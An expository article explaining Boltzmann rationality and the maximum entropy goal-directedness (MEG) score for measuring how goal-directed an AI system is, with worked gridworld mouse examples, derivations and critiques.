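# Using Boltzmann rationality to measure how agentic an AI system is

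## Noisy rational choice and the idea of scoring agency by prediction

Boltzmann rationality is a model of imperfect choice. An agent that fits the model picks better actions more often than worse ones, and a single number, the rationality parameter β, sets how strongly it favours the better ones. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have long used the model to describe people who usually do what serves their aims. More recently, researchers have also used it to measure how agentic a system is. They assume the system pursues some goal, predict its behaviour with the model, and score how much better the prediction is than chance.

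Demand for such a measure comes largely from AI safety, because many of the harms researchers fear from advanced AI involve systems pursuing goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), partly so that companies and researchers could track how goal-directed their language models are. Goal-directedness is only one part of agency, however. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists it as one of five dimensions, alongside interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy and coherence over time. A chess program, for example, can pursue checkmate without learning or acting on its own initiative.

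### Dennett's test

People say that a dog wants its dinner, that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, and that lightning looks for the best way to ground. Some of these remarks seem literally true, while others are figures of speech. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett linked such talk to its usefulness for prediction. He used the example of a person trying to predict a chess computer's next move. The person could trace the electricity through the circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance, or follow the program step by step, which he called the design stance. The best chess programs were already too complex for either method in 1971. A human player could predict better by working out the best move for the machine, given the aims of chess and the information it had, and expecting it to make that move. Dennett called this method, which treats a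 system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, the intentional stance.

A decade later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) drew the stronger conclusion that any system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. On this view, we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare three of Dennett's examples: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola of a falling stone, while a desire to reach the ground would not explain the path's shape. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. For the game-playing computer, they use the policy network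 of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a very long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. The network plays well even without searching ahead, so a goal can be a good predictor of a system that does no explicit planning. Researchers still disagree about the thermostat, and McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask only in what sense it behaves as if it were an agent.

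A system passes the test only if treating it as a rational agent adds predictive power. Dennett raised the lectern in his lecture room as a problem case. One could call it a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and this would always correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett disqualified the lectern because everybody already knew what it would do and had tailored the beliefs and desires to fit.

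The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection in the opposite direction. Martians who could compute the path of every particle would not need the stance to predict human beings, so it seems human beings would not count as agents for them. Dennett replied that anyone may adopt or refuse the stance, but how well it works for those who adopt it is an objective fact. Someone who overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking for a bottle of wine because the boss is coming to dinner, can predict that a car will soon stop on her drive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the road, and misses the pattern that the eavesdropper relied on.

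Dennett did not quantify how much the intentional stance helps with prediction. He advised starting from the assumption of perfect rationality and revising "downward as circumstances dictate", but gave no rule for how far to revise. An agency score needs a unit for the quality of a prediction and a model of agents that are imperfectly rational.

### A mouse in a gridworld

MacDermott and colleagues use a running example of a mouse in a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares. The mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares, and cheese lies on the left or right square with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and takes one step.

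The mouse's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. The rule can be random, such as "step towards the cheese with probability 0.8". A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how well it fulfils a supposed goal, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome under that policy. For this mouse it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that always stepped towards the cheese would have an expected utility of 1, and one that chose by coin flip would have 0.

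A *Markov decision process* (MDP) can describe a longer corridor that takes several steps to cross, or one with a slippery floor. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each step. It also includes a horizon, which is the number of steps, and a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less. The Markov assumption is that the present state and action contain everything that bears on what happens next. In the corridor, the state would be the positions of the mouse and the cheese. On a slippery floor, the action "left" might move the mouse left nine times in ten and leave it in place otherwise. MDPs can also describe software. *A Behavioural and Representational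 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a language model that steers through a walled grid one move at a time.

### Measuring a prediction

The usual measure of how good a probabilistic prediction is comes from information theory. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what happened, the loss is −ln *p*, measured in *nats* because the logarithm is natural. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

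If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a forecaster who knows this has an average loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50 nats per toss. This is the coin's *entropy*, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes.

*Cross-entropy* is the average loss when the forecaster's probabilities may differ from the true ones. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, a forecast of 50% heads has an average loss of 0.69 nats per toss. A forecast of 90% heads has a loss of 0.54, slightly more than a forecast of the true 80%. A forecast of 99% heads has a loss of 0.93, which is worse than the 50% forecast because the loss is so large whenever the coin lands tails. A model of goal pursuit scored by cross-entropy therefore has to get the amount of error right as well as the direction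 of the behaviour.

Dennett's chess example can now have a number. He observed that a typical position offers very many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen with anything to be said for them. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the machine always plays one of the best six. Guessing evenly among all 30 costs ln 30, or 3.40 nats. Guessing evenly among the six costs 1.79. Supposing that the machine wants to win has gained the forecaster 1.61 nats per move, even though it never singles out the move. (Even guessing is a weak rival, it should be said. The lectern failed against a stronger one, namely what the audience already knew.)

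### The Boltzmann rule

Listing "good" moves by hand will not do in general. The Boltzmann rule turns the values of the actions into probabilities. If Q(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in state *s*, the expected utility that follows from taking it, then

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

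Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0. At β = 0 the values have no effect and each action has probability 0.5. At β = 1 the better action has probability *e*/(*e* + 1), about 0.73, and at β = 5 about 0.993. As β goes to infinity the agent becomes optimal, and a negative β describes an agent that favours the worse action. Some papers write the rule with a temperature, 1/β, so a higher temperature means more random choices. The probabilities depend only on β times the difference in value, so a β of 5 can't be interpreted without knowing the units of utility.

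The rule also makes small mistakes more common than large ones. If the agent has three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and β = 5, it takes them with probabilities of about 0.62, 0.38 and 0.004. An epsilon-greedy policy, the simple alternative that Orseau and colleagues use, takes a best action except with some fixed probability epsilon, and its choice among the worse actions does not depend on their values.

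Several fields arrived at this formula separately. In physics, a system in thermal equilibrium occupies a state with probability proportional to the exponential of minus the state's energy over temperature, a law named after Ludwig Boltzmann. In psychology, R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive weight and that people choose in proportion to the weights. Writing each weight as an exponential gives the Boltzmann form. A well-known weakness of Luce's axiom is that splitting one action into two copies changes the model's predictions. For example, if a commuter is indifferent between a car and a red bus, each has probability one half, but adding a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one lowers the car's probability to one third.

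Economists know the formula as the logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s to study choices such as how people travel to work. In his version, the chooser makes no mistakes, but each option's utility includes a component the researcher cannot see. If these hidden components follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the researcher's best forecast is exactly the logit formula. β can therefore reflect either the agent's errors or the observer's ignorance, and choice frequencies alone do not distinguish the two.

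### Why maximum entropy leads to it

Goal-directedness scores take their justification from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who argued in 1957 that someone with partial knowledge should adopt the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what they know. Any other choice smuggles in an assumption. Apply this to an agent about which the observer knows only how well it does, that is, its expected utility *u*. For a single decision the derivation takes a few lines. Let action *i* have value *v*ᵢ and probability *p*ᵢ. The task is to maximise −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ while keeping Σ *p*ᵢ = 1 and Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ = *u*. Attaching a Lagrange multiplier μ to the first constraint and β to the second, and setting the derivative for each *p*ᵢ to zero, gives

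$$-\ln p_i - 1 + \mu + \beta v_i = 0.$$

So ln *p*ᵢ is β*v*ᵢ plus the same constant for every action, and *p*ᵢ is proportional to exp(β*v*ᵢ). The rationality parameter β is the rate, in nats per unit of expected utility, at which the entropy of the agent's behaviour must fall as expected utility rises.

An expected utility of 0.6 is compatible with a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time on either side, and also with a lopsided mouse that always finds it on the left but only 60% of the time on the right. The even mouse's behaviour has an entropy of 0.50 nats and the lopsided mouse's has 0.34, so under the maximum entropy principle an observer who knows only the expected utility should predict the even mouse's behaviour. That forecast has an expected log loss of 0.50 nats for both mice. For the lopsided mouse, this is 0.16 nats more than the entropy of its behaviour, because the behaviour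 has a regularity that the supposed desire for cheese does not explain.

Brian Ziebart and his co-workers extended this reasoning to decisions over time. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used maximum entropy to model drivers' route preferences from noisy, imperfect records. An agent cannot base its actions on chance events that haven't happened yet, so Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, maximised *causal* entropy, which counts the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has seen so far. Gleave and Toyer point out that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would instead bias the model towards actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. The resulting policy again has the Boltzmann form at every step, but the exponent contains a "soft" value,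 which allows for the agent's later choices being noisy too. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that, among predictors given the same average facts about behaviour, theirs has the smallest worst-case loss.

They tested the model on a simulated helicopter, using five flights of 100 time steps each from a controller designed for hovering, with noise added to make the flights imperfect. They then tried to recover the costs the pilot was minimising. An earlier method that looks for an optimal pilot did poorly, because no cost function had an optimal flight matching the demonstrations. The maximum causal entropy model allows for error, and the controller built from its recovered costs did at least as well as the demonstrations.

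### Which goal, and how far any goal

The helicopter experiment is an example of *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward or utility function from observed behaviour. IRL assumes that the system has a goal. If a mouse chooses every step by flipping a coin, an IRL algorithm will still return whichever reward function best fits its path. Orseau and colleagues point out that inferring a system's intentions does not establish whether to class it as an agent.

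MacDermott and colleagues use Ziebart's framework to measure how far a system can be seen as pursuing a goal, rather than to infer which goal it has. For a given utility function, they take the most random policy at each attainable level of expected utility. In an MDP, these are Boltzmann policies that differ only in β and range from the worst possible to optimal. MEG is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's behaviour than uniform guessing does, measured in log-probability.

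Answering one of the two questions may not settle the other. The coin-flipping mouse has a best-fitting goal but scores zero. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores as high as the gridworld allows, but a desire for the cheese and a desire for whichever square smells of cheese fit its behaviour equally well. According to Gleave and Toyer, the central difficulty of IRL is that many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour, and some of them would lead to different actions in states the observer never saw. A high score can therefore be good evidence that a system is pursuing something without showing what it would do in other states.

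## How the score is computed for a given utility function

For a given utility function *U*, the candidate models of a system are the most random policies at each attainable level of expected utility, and MEG is the best candidate's gain over uniform guessing. MacDermott and colleagues write this as

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi'(A_t \mid S_t) - \ln \frac{1}{k_t}\right)\right]$$

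where π is the system's own policy, Π_U is the set of maximum entropy policies for *U*, and *k*ₜ is the number of actions available at step *t*. The expectation runs over the states and actions that π itself produces.

The set has to include mediocre policies as well as optimal ones. If it contained only optimal policies for reaching the cheese, a single wrong step by the mouse would have probability zero and the loss would be infinite.

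The definition applies to any causal influence diagram, which is a graph of variables and causal links in which some variables are decisions and others are utilities. The algorithm works for one kind of causal influence diagram, the MDP.

### The mouse's score

The mouse in the three-square grid steps towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the utility function gives +1 for cheese and −1 for none. A Boltzmann mouse with rationality parameter β steps towards the cheese with probability

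$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta}}.$$

When an event happens 80% of the time, a forecast of 80% gives the highest average log-probability, so the best-fitting β is the one that makes this expression equal 0.8. That requires *e*^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. As with the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the average log-probability is −0.50 under this model and −0.69 under uniform guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats.

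For a mouse that always steps towards the cheese, the model fits best as β goes to infinity. It then predicts every step with certainty, and the score is 0.69. For the coin-flipping mouse, the model fits best at β = 0, where it is the same as the baseline, so the score is 0.

### Soft values when there are several decisions

With more than one decision, the Boltzmann rule needs soft values, which allow for the agent's later mistakes. *Soft value iteration*, which MacDermott and colleagues take over from Ziebart's work, computes them by starting at the last decision and working backwards. Let *r*ₜ be the utility collected at step *t*, so that *U* is the sum of these amounts. Then

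$$Q_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid s, a\right], \qquad V_t(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_a \exp(\beta\, Q_t(s,a)),$$

with *V* equal to zero after the last decision. The policy gives action *a* the probability exp(β(*Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) − *V*ₜ(*s*))), which is the Boltzmann rule with *V* doing the work of the denominator. Ordinary value iteration has the same structure, except that *V* is the value of the best action. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in an MDP each attainable expected utility has exactly one maximum entropy policy and that it has this form.

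For example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares, with cheese at the right-hand end, and makes two moves. Ending on the cheese has utility 1, and ending anywhere else has utility 0. With β = ln 3, a utility of 1 has weight *e*^β = 3 and a utility of 0 has weight 1.

The calculation starts with the second move. If the mouse is next to the cheese, "right" has weight 3 and "left" has weight 1, so it goes right with probability 3/4. The soft value of that square is ln 4 / ln 3, or 1.26. If the mouse is on the other side of the middle, it can no longer reach the cheese, so both moves have weight 1 and the soft value is ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63.

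For the first move, multiplying the soft values by β and exponentiating gives weights of 4 for "right" and 2 for "left", so the mouse goes right with probability 2/3. An agent that assumed it would act perfectly afterwards would value the two squares at 1 and 0 and go right with probability 3/4. Overall, the model mouse gets the cheese with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, compared with 1/4 for a random walker.

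A square can have a soft value of 1.26, even though the cheese is worth only 1, because soft values include a bonus for randomness. A soft value is the expected utility plus 1/β times the entropy of the choices still to come. With this bonus, the model mouse takes the path to the cheese half the time and each of the other three paths one time in six, which is the most random policy that gets the cheese half the time.

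### Fitting the rationality parameter

Only β varies among the model policies, so finding the best predictor means finding the best β. A cancellation makes this easy. The log-probability of an action under the model is β(*Q*ₜ − *V*ₜ), and on average *Q*ₜ equals *r*ₜ + *V*ₜ₊₁. In the sum over all steps, each intermediate soft value therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

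$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \ln \pi_\beta(A_t \mid S_t)\right] = \beta\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - V_0\right),$$

where *V*₀ is the soft value of the start state, averaged over start states if there are several. Gleave and Toyer derive this sum on the way to showing that maximum causal entropy and maximum likelihood lead to the same reward function when rewards are linear in a set of features.

The slope of the expression with respect to β is the expected utility of the system minus that of the model policy, so β should increase if the system does better than the model and decrease if it does worse. Any local maximum is also a global maximum, because the expression is concave in β. This follows from the convexity of β*V*₀, which is built from averages and logarithms of sums of exponentials, both of which preserve convexity.

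The algorithm of MacDermott and colleagues follows directly:

1. Choose a starting β and a learning rate.
2. Run soft value iteration to get the model policy for that β.
3. Compute the expected utility of the system and of the model policy, and subtract the second from the first.
4. Multiply the difference by the learning rate and add it to β.
5. Repeat from step 2 until β settles, then return the average log-probability of the system's actions minus that of uniform guessing.

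In the mouse example, β starts at 0 with a learning rate of 1. The model mouse has an expected utility of 0 and the real mouse has 0.6, so β rises to 0.6. This raises the model's expected utility to 0.537, and the remaining gap of 0.063 moves β to 0.663. The next step moves β to 0.683, and further steps converge to ln 2. For a perfect mouse, β would grow without bound, but the score would still converge to 0.69.

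*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that connects economists' logit models with IRL, describes the same stopping point, where the expectations match and the maximum entropy and maximum likelihood solutions coincide. It also notes that methods like this one are computationally demanding because, at every iteration, they have to solve the soft value equations and compute how often each state occurs. This is trivial for a corridor but may be infeasible for a large environment.

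A measurer who has only recordings of the system can estimate the score by replacing the expectation with an average over the recorded runs. This estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges on the true score as the recordings accumulate, but it is biased upward, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. The bias arises because fitting β to a sample also fits the chance patterns in that sample. For example, the coin-flipping mouse has a true score of zero, but its estimated score over ten recorded trials averages about 0.05 nats, because ten coin flips usually do not split evenly.

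### Performance on a different scale

The cancellation has a consequence that is easy to miss in the definition. Adding back the baseline, the score for a given β is

$$\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - V_0\right) + \sum_t \ln k_t.$$

The soft value *V*₀ depends on β, the utility function and the environment, but not on the system. The last term does not depend on the system either, as long as the number of available actions at each step is fixed in advance. The system's policy affects the score only through its expected utility, so in an MDP, any two policies with the same expected utility have the same known-utility score, however differently they behave.

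At the best β, the model policy has the same expected utility as the system. Putting the model policy itself into the cancelled sum gives the same number, and a policy's average log-probability of its own actions is minus its entropy. So

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \sum_t \ln k_t - H(\pi_\beta),$$

the loss from uniform guessing minus the entropy of the fitted policy. For the mouse, *V*₀ is ln 2.5 / ln 2 = 1.32, and β(0.6 − 1.32) is −0.50, as before. The fitted policy has an entropy of 0.50, and 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. In the corridor, a mouse that gets the cheese half the time scores 1.39 − 1.24 = 0.14.

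The conversion from performance to score is far from linear, as these values for the mouse in the three-square grid show.

| How often the mouse gets the cheese | Expected utility | Best-fitting β | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 2.30 | 0.64 |
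| 100% | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |

When expected utility changes slightly, the score changes by β nats per unit of utility. Above chance level, the score always rises with performance, slowly at first and then steeply. Raising performance from 50% to 60% adds 0.02 nats, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.33.

So for a known utility function, the score depends on the system only through its average performance. The lopsided mouse, which does better on the left than on the right, scores 0.19, the same as the even mouse. A mouse that always steps left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, and assuming that it wants cheese does not help predict what it does.

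The conversion puts performance on a common scale that sets a random policy at zero and accounts for the task's difficulty. Getting the cheese half the time scores zero in the three-square grid but 0.14 nats in the corridor, where a random policy succeeds less often.

The known-utility score is also the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniformly random behaviour among policies that achieve the system's expected utility. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is the extra loss from forecasting with one of them when the other is true.

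*Optimisation Measures* (2023), a forum post that preceded the MEG paper, presents a similar idea from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who measures the optimisation in an outcome as the smallest change to the default needed to do at least as well as that outcome. If the default is random behaviour and the change is measured by divergence, his formula also gives the mouse 0.19.

The post also explains why a measure like this should not be linear. It lists several reasonable requirements, among them that the measure should be zero when expected utility is unchanged, should rise with expected utility, and should not depend on the units. Adding the requirement that a random mixture of two behaviours get the average of their scores leaves only expected utility, with some choice of zero and unit. Garrabrant's proposal and MEG both drop the averaging requirement. Suppose a mouse heads straight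 for the cheese on half of its trials and flips a coin on the rest. It gets the cheese 75% of the time and scores 0.13, while the average of the two behaviours' scores is 0.35.

### Units, limits and the number of decisions

Doubling the utility of the cheese, or adding 10 to every outcome, should not make a mouse more goal-directed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an earlier post in the same series, explains that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives utilities from an agent's choices among gambles, fixes them only up to a choice of zero point and unit. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG does not depend on either. If *U* becomes *aU* + *b*, where *a* is not zero, the policies that had expected utility *u* now have *au* + *b*. They are still the same group, so the most random policy among them is unchanged. The set of model policies is therefore the same, and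 so is the score. Only β changes, to β/*a*. If the cheese is worth +2 and its absence −2, the mouse's best-fitting β is 0.35 instead of 0.69. The proof relies on refitting β each time, since the score would depend on the units if β were fixed in advance.

The score cannot be negative, because the uniform policy is always among the candidates and would give exactly zero. It also can't exceed the loss from uniform guessing, Σ ln *k*ₜ, because no log-probability is greater than zero. A system reaches this maximum if only one policy is optimal and the system follows it. Such a policy must be deterministic, so it is its own maximum entropy model and assigns probability 1 to each action the system takes.

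If there are several optimal policies, even a perfect system scores below the ceiling. If *m* of *n* actions are optimal, the model splits its probability evenly among them, and an optimal choice scores ln(*n*/*m*). This makes sense if the score measures evidence, because a system is more likely to follow an optimal policy by accident when there are many. If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, every policy is optimal and scores zero.

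An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that an optimal policy tends to score lower when the goal is easier to reach. They used CliffWorld, a gridworld of 4 by 10 squares in which the agent has to cross from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent an extra square up. The reward is +10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. They scored an optimal policy for goal regions of one to four squares. The scores were 37.8 nats for one square, 21.4 for two, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four, so the slight rise at four squares goes against the trend.

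In the same environment, epsilon-greedy policies, which act at random with probability epsilon, scored 2.4 when epsilon was 0.1 and 0.20 when it was 0.5. Occasional random moves are evidently very harmful near a cliff. The score was 0.001 when epsilon was 0.8 and 0.008 when it was 0.9. That small rise could be an artefact of the fitting. It could also be real, because a policy that keeps heading past a cliff and often slips may do worse than moving at random, and a system that does worse than chance has a positive score.

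The ceiling is a sum over decisions, so larger problems allow higher scores. The 80% mouse scores 0.19 nats on a single trial and 1.93 on ten separate trials, although it pursues cheese no more reliably. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. On this interpretation, 1.93 nats means that a typical record of ten trials is about seven times as probable under the fitted model as under coin-flipping. Comparing systems across tasks of different lengths therefore requires correcting for length. One simple option is to divide by the ceiling, which gives this mouse 0.28 for any number of trials.

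MEG's growth with the number of trials also connects it to an older measure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to score an outcome by the negative logarithm of the probability of doing at least as well by default. The second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores two bits, because that probability is 2/8. On a single trial, this measure rewards luck, since a coin-flipping mouse gets one bit whenever it finds the cheese. Over many trials, the luck averages out. The probability that a coin-flipping mouse finds the cheese at least 80 times in 100 is no more than exp(−100 × 0.193), about four in a billion. As the number of trials grows with the success rate held at 80%, the negative natural logarithm of this probability, divided by the number of trials, approaches the MEG score of 0.19.

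### Doing the opposite

A mouse that steps *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. Its best-fitting β is −ln 2, and the model predicts the mouse's behavior just as well. This follows from the invariance result, which allows *a* to be negative. A utility function and its negative have the same set of model policies, so the score can't distinguish wanting cheese from wanting to avoid it.

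MacDermott and colleagues defend giving the cheese-avoiding mouse a positive score. They argue that the score measures how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident, and that never finding the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always finding it. For anyone who disagrees, they also offer a signed version, which multiplies the score by −1 whenever the system's expected utility is lower than the uniform policy's. The cheese-avoiding mouse would then get −0.19.

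The choice depends on the purpose. If the question is how well a system serves *U*, the theorem on gambles supports the signed version, because it allows a change of units but not a reversal of preferences. *Optimisation Measures* also requires its measures to be negative when expected utility falls. But a safety researcher may want to know whether a system's behaviour is aimed at some variable, in either direction. The signed version ranks a system that reliably lowers *U* below a random one, so the researcher loses information unless they look at the size of the number as well as its sign.

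The best and worst policies can have different scores. In the corridor, only one of the four paths leads to the cheese, so a mouse that always reaches it gets the maximum score of 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats. The most random policy that always misses the cheese uses the other three paths equally. Its entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, so its score is 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29 nats. This score is low because most paths miss the cheese, so always missing it is weak evidence of aversion.

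### Goals the system cannot affect

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it has no influence over. If no decision has a causal path to anything that *U* depends on, all policies have the same expected utility. The set of models then contains only the most random policy, which is the uniform one. Since the score measures how much better a model in the set predicts the system's behaviour than the uniform policy does, it is zero. For example, a mouse whose every step is determined by the weather forecast scores zero for wanting sunshine, because its steps don't affect the weather.

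Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the definition on three unusual versions of the mouse story. In one, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at obtaining cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, since any agent would count as directed towards anything outside its influence. They acknowledge that the score in this case is zero, but reply that zero is also the highest score possible there, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed.

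The score avoids the charge of permissiveness because it subtracts the baseline. The charge does apply to an informal definition on which a system pursues a goal if its behaviour fits the hypothesis that it does. In a grid without cheese, every behaviour scores zero, as the coin-flipping mouse does when there is cheese, and this means only that none of those behaviours provides any evidence. Another part of the objection still holds, because a starving mouse and an indifferent one both score zero in the empty grid, even if they would behave quite differently once someone added cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept this kind of limit, and write that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

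In another version, a stone takes the mouse's place. It cannot move, so its random behaviour and its optimal behaviour are the same. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the zero-influence result may already cover this case, and it does. If the stone has only one action, the maximum score is ln 1 = 0. If the modeller gives it the actions "left" and "right" but neither moves it, the score is still zero because the stone has no influence on where it ends up. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that comparing an agent's behaviour with the best it is capable of could handle such cases more generally.

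Their last version replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They doubt that the zero-influence result helps here, because that depends on how one formalises the situation and on what it means to affect the utility. The doubt is fair as far as the theorem's wording goes. The theorem assumes that no arrows run from the decision to the outcome, but a natural causal diagram has such arrows, because the mouse's move influences its path and its path leads to the black hole.

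However, its proof assumes only that all policies have the same expected utility. This is true of the mouse and the black hole whatever arrows the diagram contains, so the score is zero. The score can become positive if the utility function also depends on something the mouse can change, such as how long it takes to fall in. If falling in sooner gives higher utility, a mouse that heads straight for the hole does better than one that dawdles, and its directness is evidence that it wants to arrive early.

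## What the noise parameter does to the score

A utility function ranks a system's options, but how often the system should be expected to choose a lower-ranked option also depends on β. A measurer can fix β in advance, fit it to the behaviour, or average the predictions over many values.

### Fixing, fitting and averaging

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that researchers who infer rewards from human behaviour often leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. MacDermott and colleagues show why setting β to 1 doesn't work for a goal-directedness score. In the three-square grid, finding the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, so a Boltzmann mouse with β = 1 steps towards the cheese with probability 0.88. If the real mouse always steps towards the cheese, the average log-probability of its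 steps under this model is −0.13. Doubling the utilities raises the model's probability to 0.98 and the average log-probability to −0.018, so the real mouse looks more goal-directed even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

Changing the units can have a worse effect when the mouse makes mistakes. With β fixed at 1, the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.166 nats under the original utilities and −0.125 under the doubled ones, so including the same goal improves the prediction in the first case and worsens it in the second. Fitting β removes the problem because the score is then 0.19 nats in either set of units.

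Guessing β too high is riskier than guessing it too low. The average log-probability is concave in β and the score is zero at β = 0, so any β between zero and the best fit gives a score between zero and the best-fit score. Above the best fit, the score has no lower bound. The 80% mouse's score turns negative once β passes 1.64 and keeps falling as β increases.

Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in reward learning. They simulated people of varying rationality who guided a learner in gridworlds by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes or stopping a robot. The learner then inferred the reward function using β = 1, a fitted β or the true β. The fitted value worked about as well as the true one. Overestimating β harmed the inference much more than underestimating it, because a high β implies that mistakes are rare, so the learner treats each mistake as evidence of a preference.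 They also prove that the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially with the assumed β whenever the person chooses badly. If the person never chooses badly, the true reward function is among the most likely ones at any β.

The third treatment is to average. Orseau and colleagues do this for the epsilon of an epsilon-greedy policy, giving every value from 0 to 1 equal prior weight. In their version, epsilon is the probability of taking an action that is not the best. With two actions, one of them best, the probability of a particular record of *T* choices that contains *k* best ones comes out as

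$$\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}.$$

If a mouse finds the cheese on eight trials out of ten, the probability of that record, averaged uniformly over error rates from 0 to 1, is 1/495. Under coin-flipping it is 1/1024, so the gain is 0.73 nats. Fitting the error rate to the same record would give a gain of 1.93 nats. The averaged gain is lower because the error rate isn't known beforehand. For a record with five successes in ten, the fitted gain is zero and the averaged gain is −1.00 nats, which counts as evidence against the goal.

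Averaging corrects fitting's upward bias on short records but overshoots somewhat. Over ten trials, a coin-flipping mouse scores 0.53 nats on average with fitting and −0.52 with averaging. The gap per trial shrinks as records get longer. It is 0.12 nats for eight successes in ten trials and 0.02 for 80 successes in 100, where fitting gives 19.3 nats in total and averaging gives 17.0. The drawback of averaging is that it requires choosing a prior. A uniform prior is natural for epsilon, which lies between 0 and 1, but β has no upper limit and depends on the units of utility, so no prior on it is neutral.

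### Why β is not itself the score

Since β runs from random choice to perfect choice, one could skip the prediction step and report β as the measure. Helzner (2026) does something close to this in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*. He fits the parameter to the choices of two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and interprets it as how closely they follow the expected-utility ranking that the choice model attributes to them.

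The value of β depends on the units of utility, so Helzner assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. Even on this scale, the same β can mean different things in different tasks. One of his tasks was to pick insurance claims for investigation, with three possible outcomes, and the other was to choose among gambles with four. He wanted priors under which a simulated agent would take the best option a little over three-quarters of the time, which required a median β of about 20 for the claims and about 33 for the gambles. Helzner therefore compares β values only within a single design and does not treat them as a general ranking of how rational the models are.

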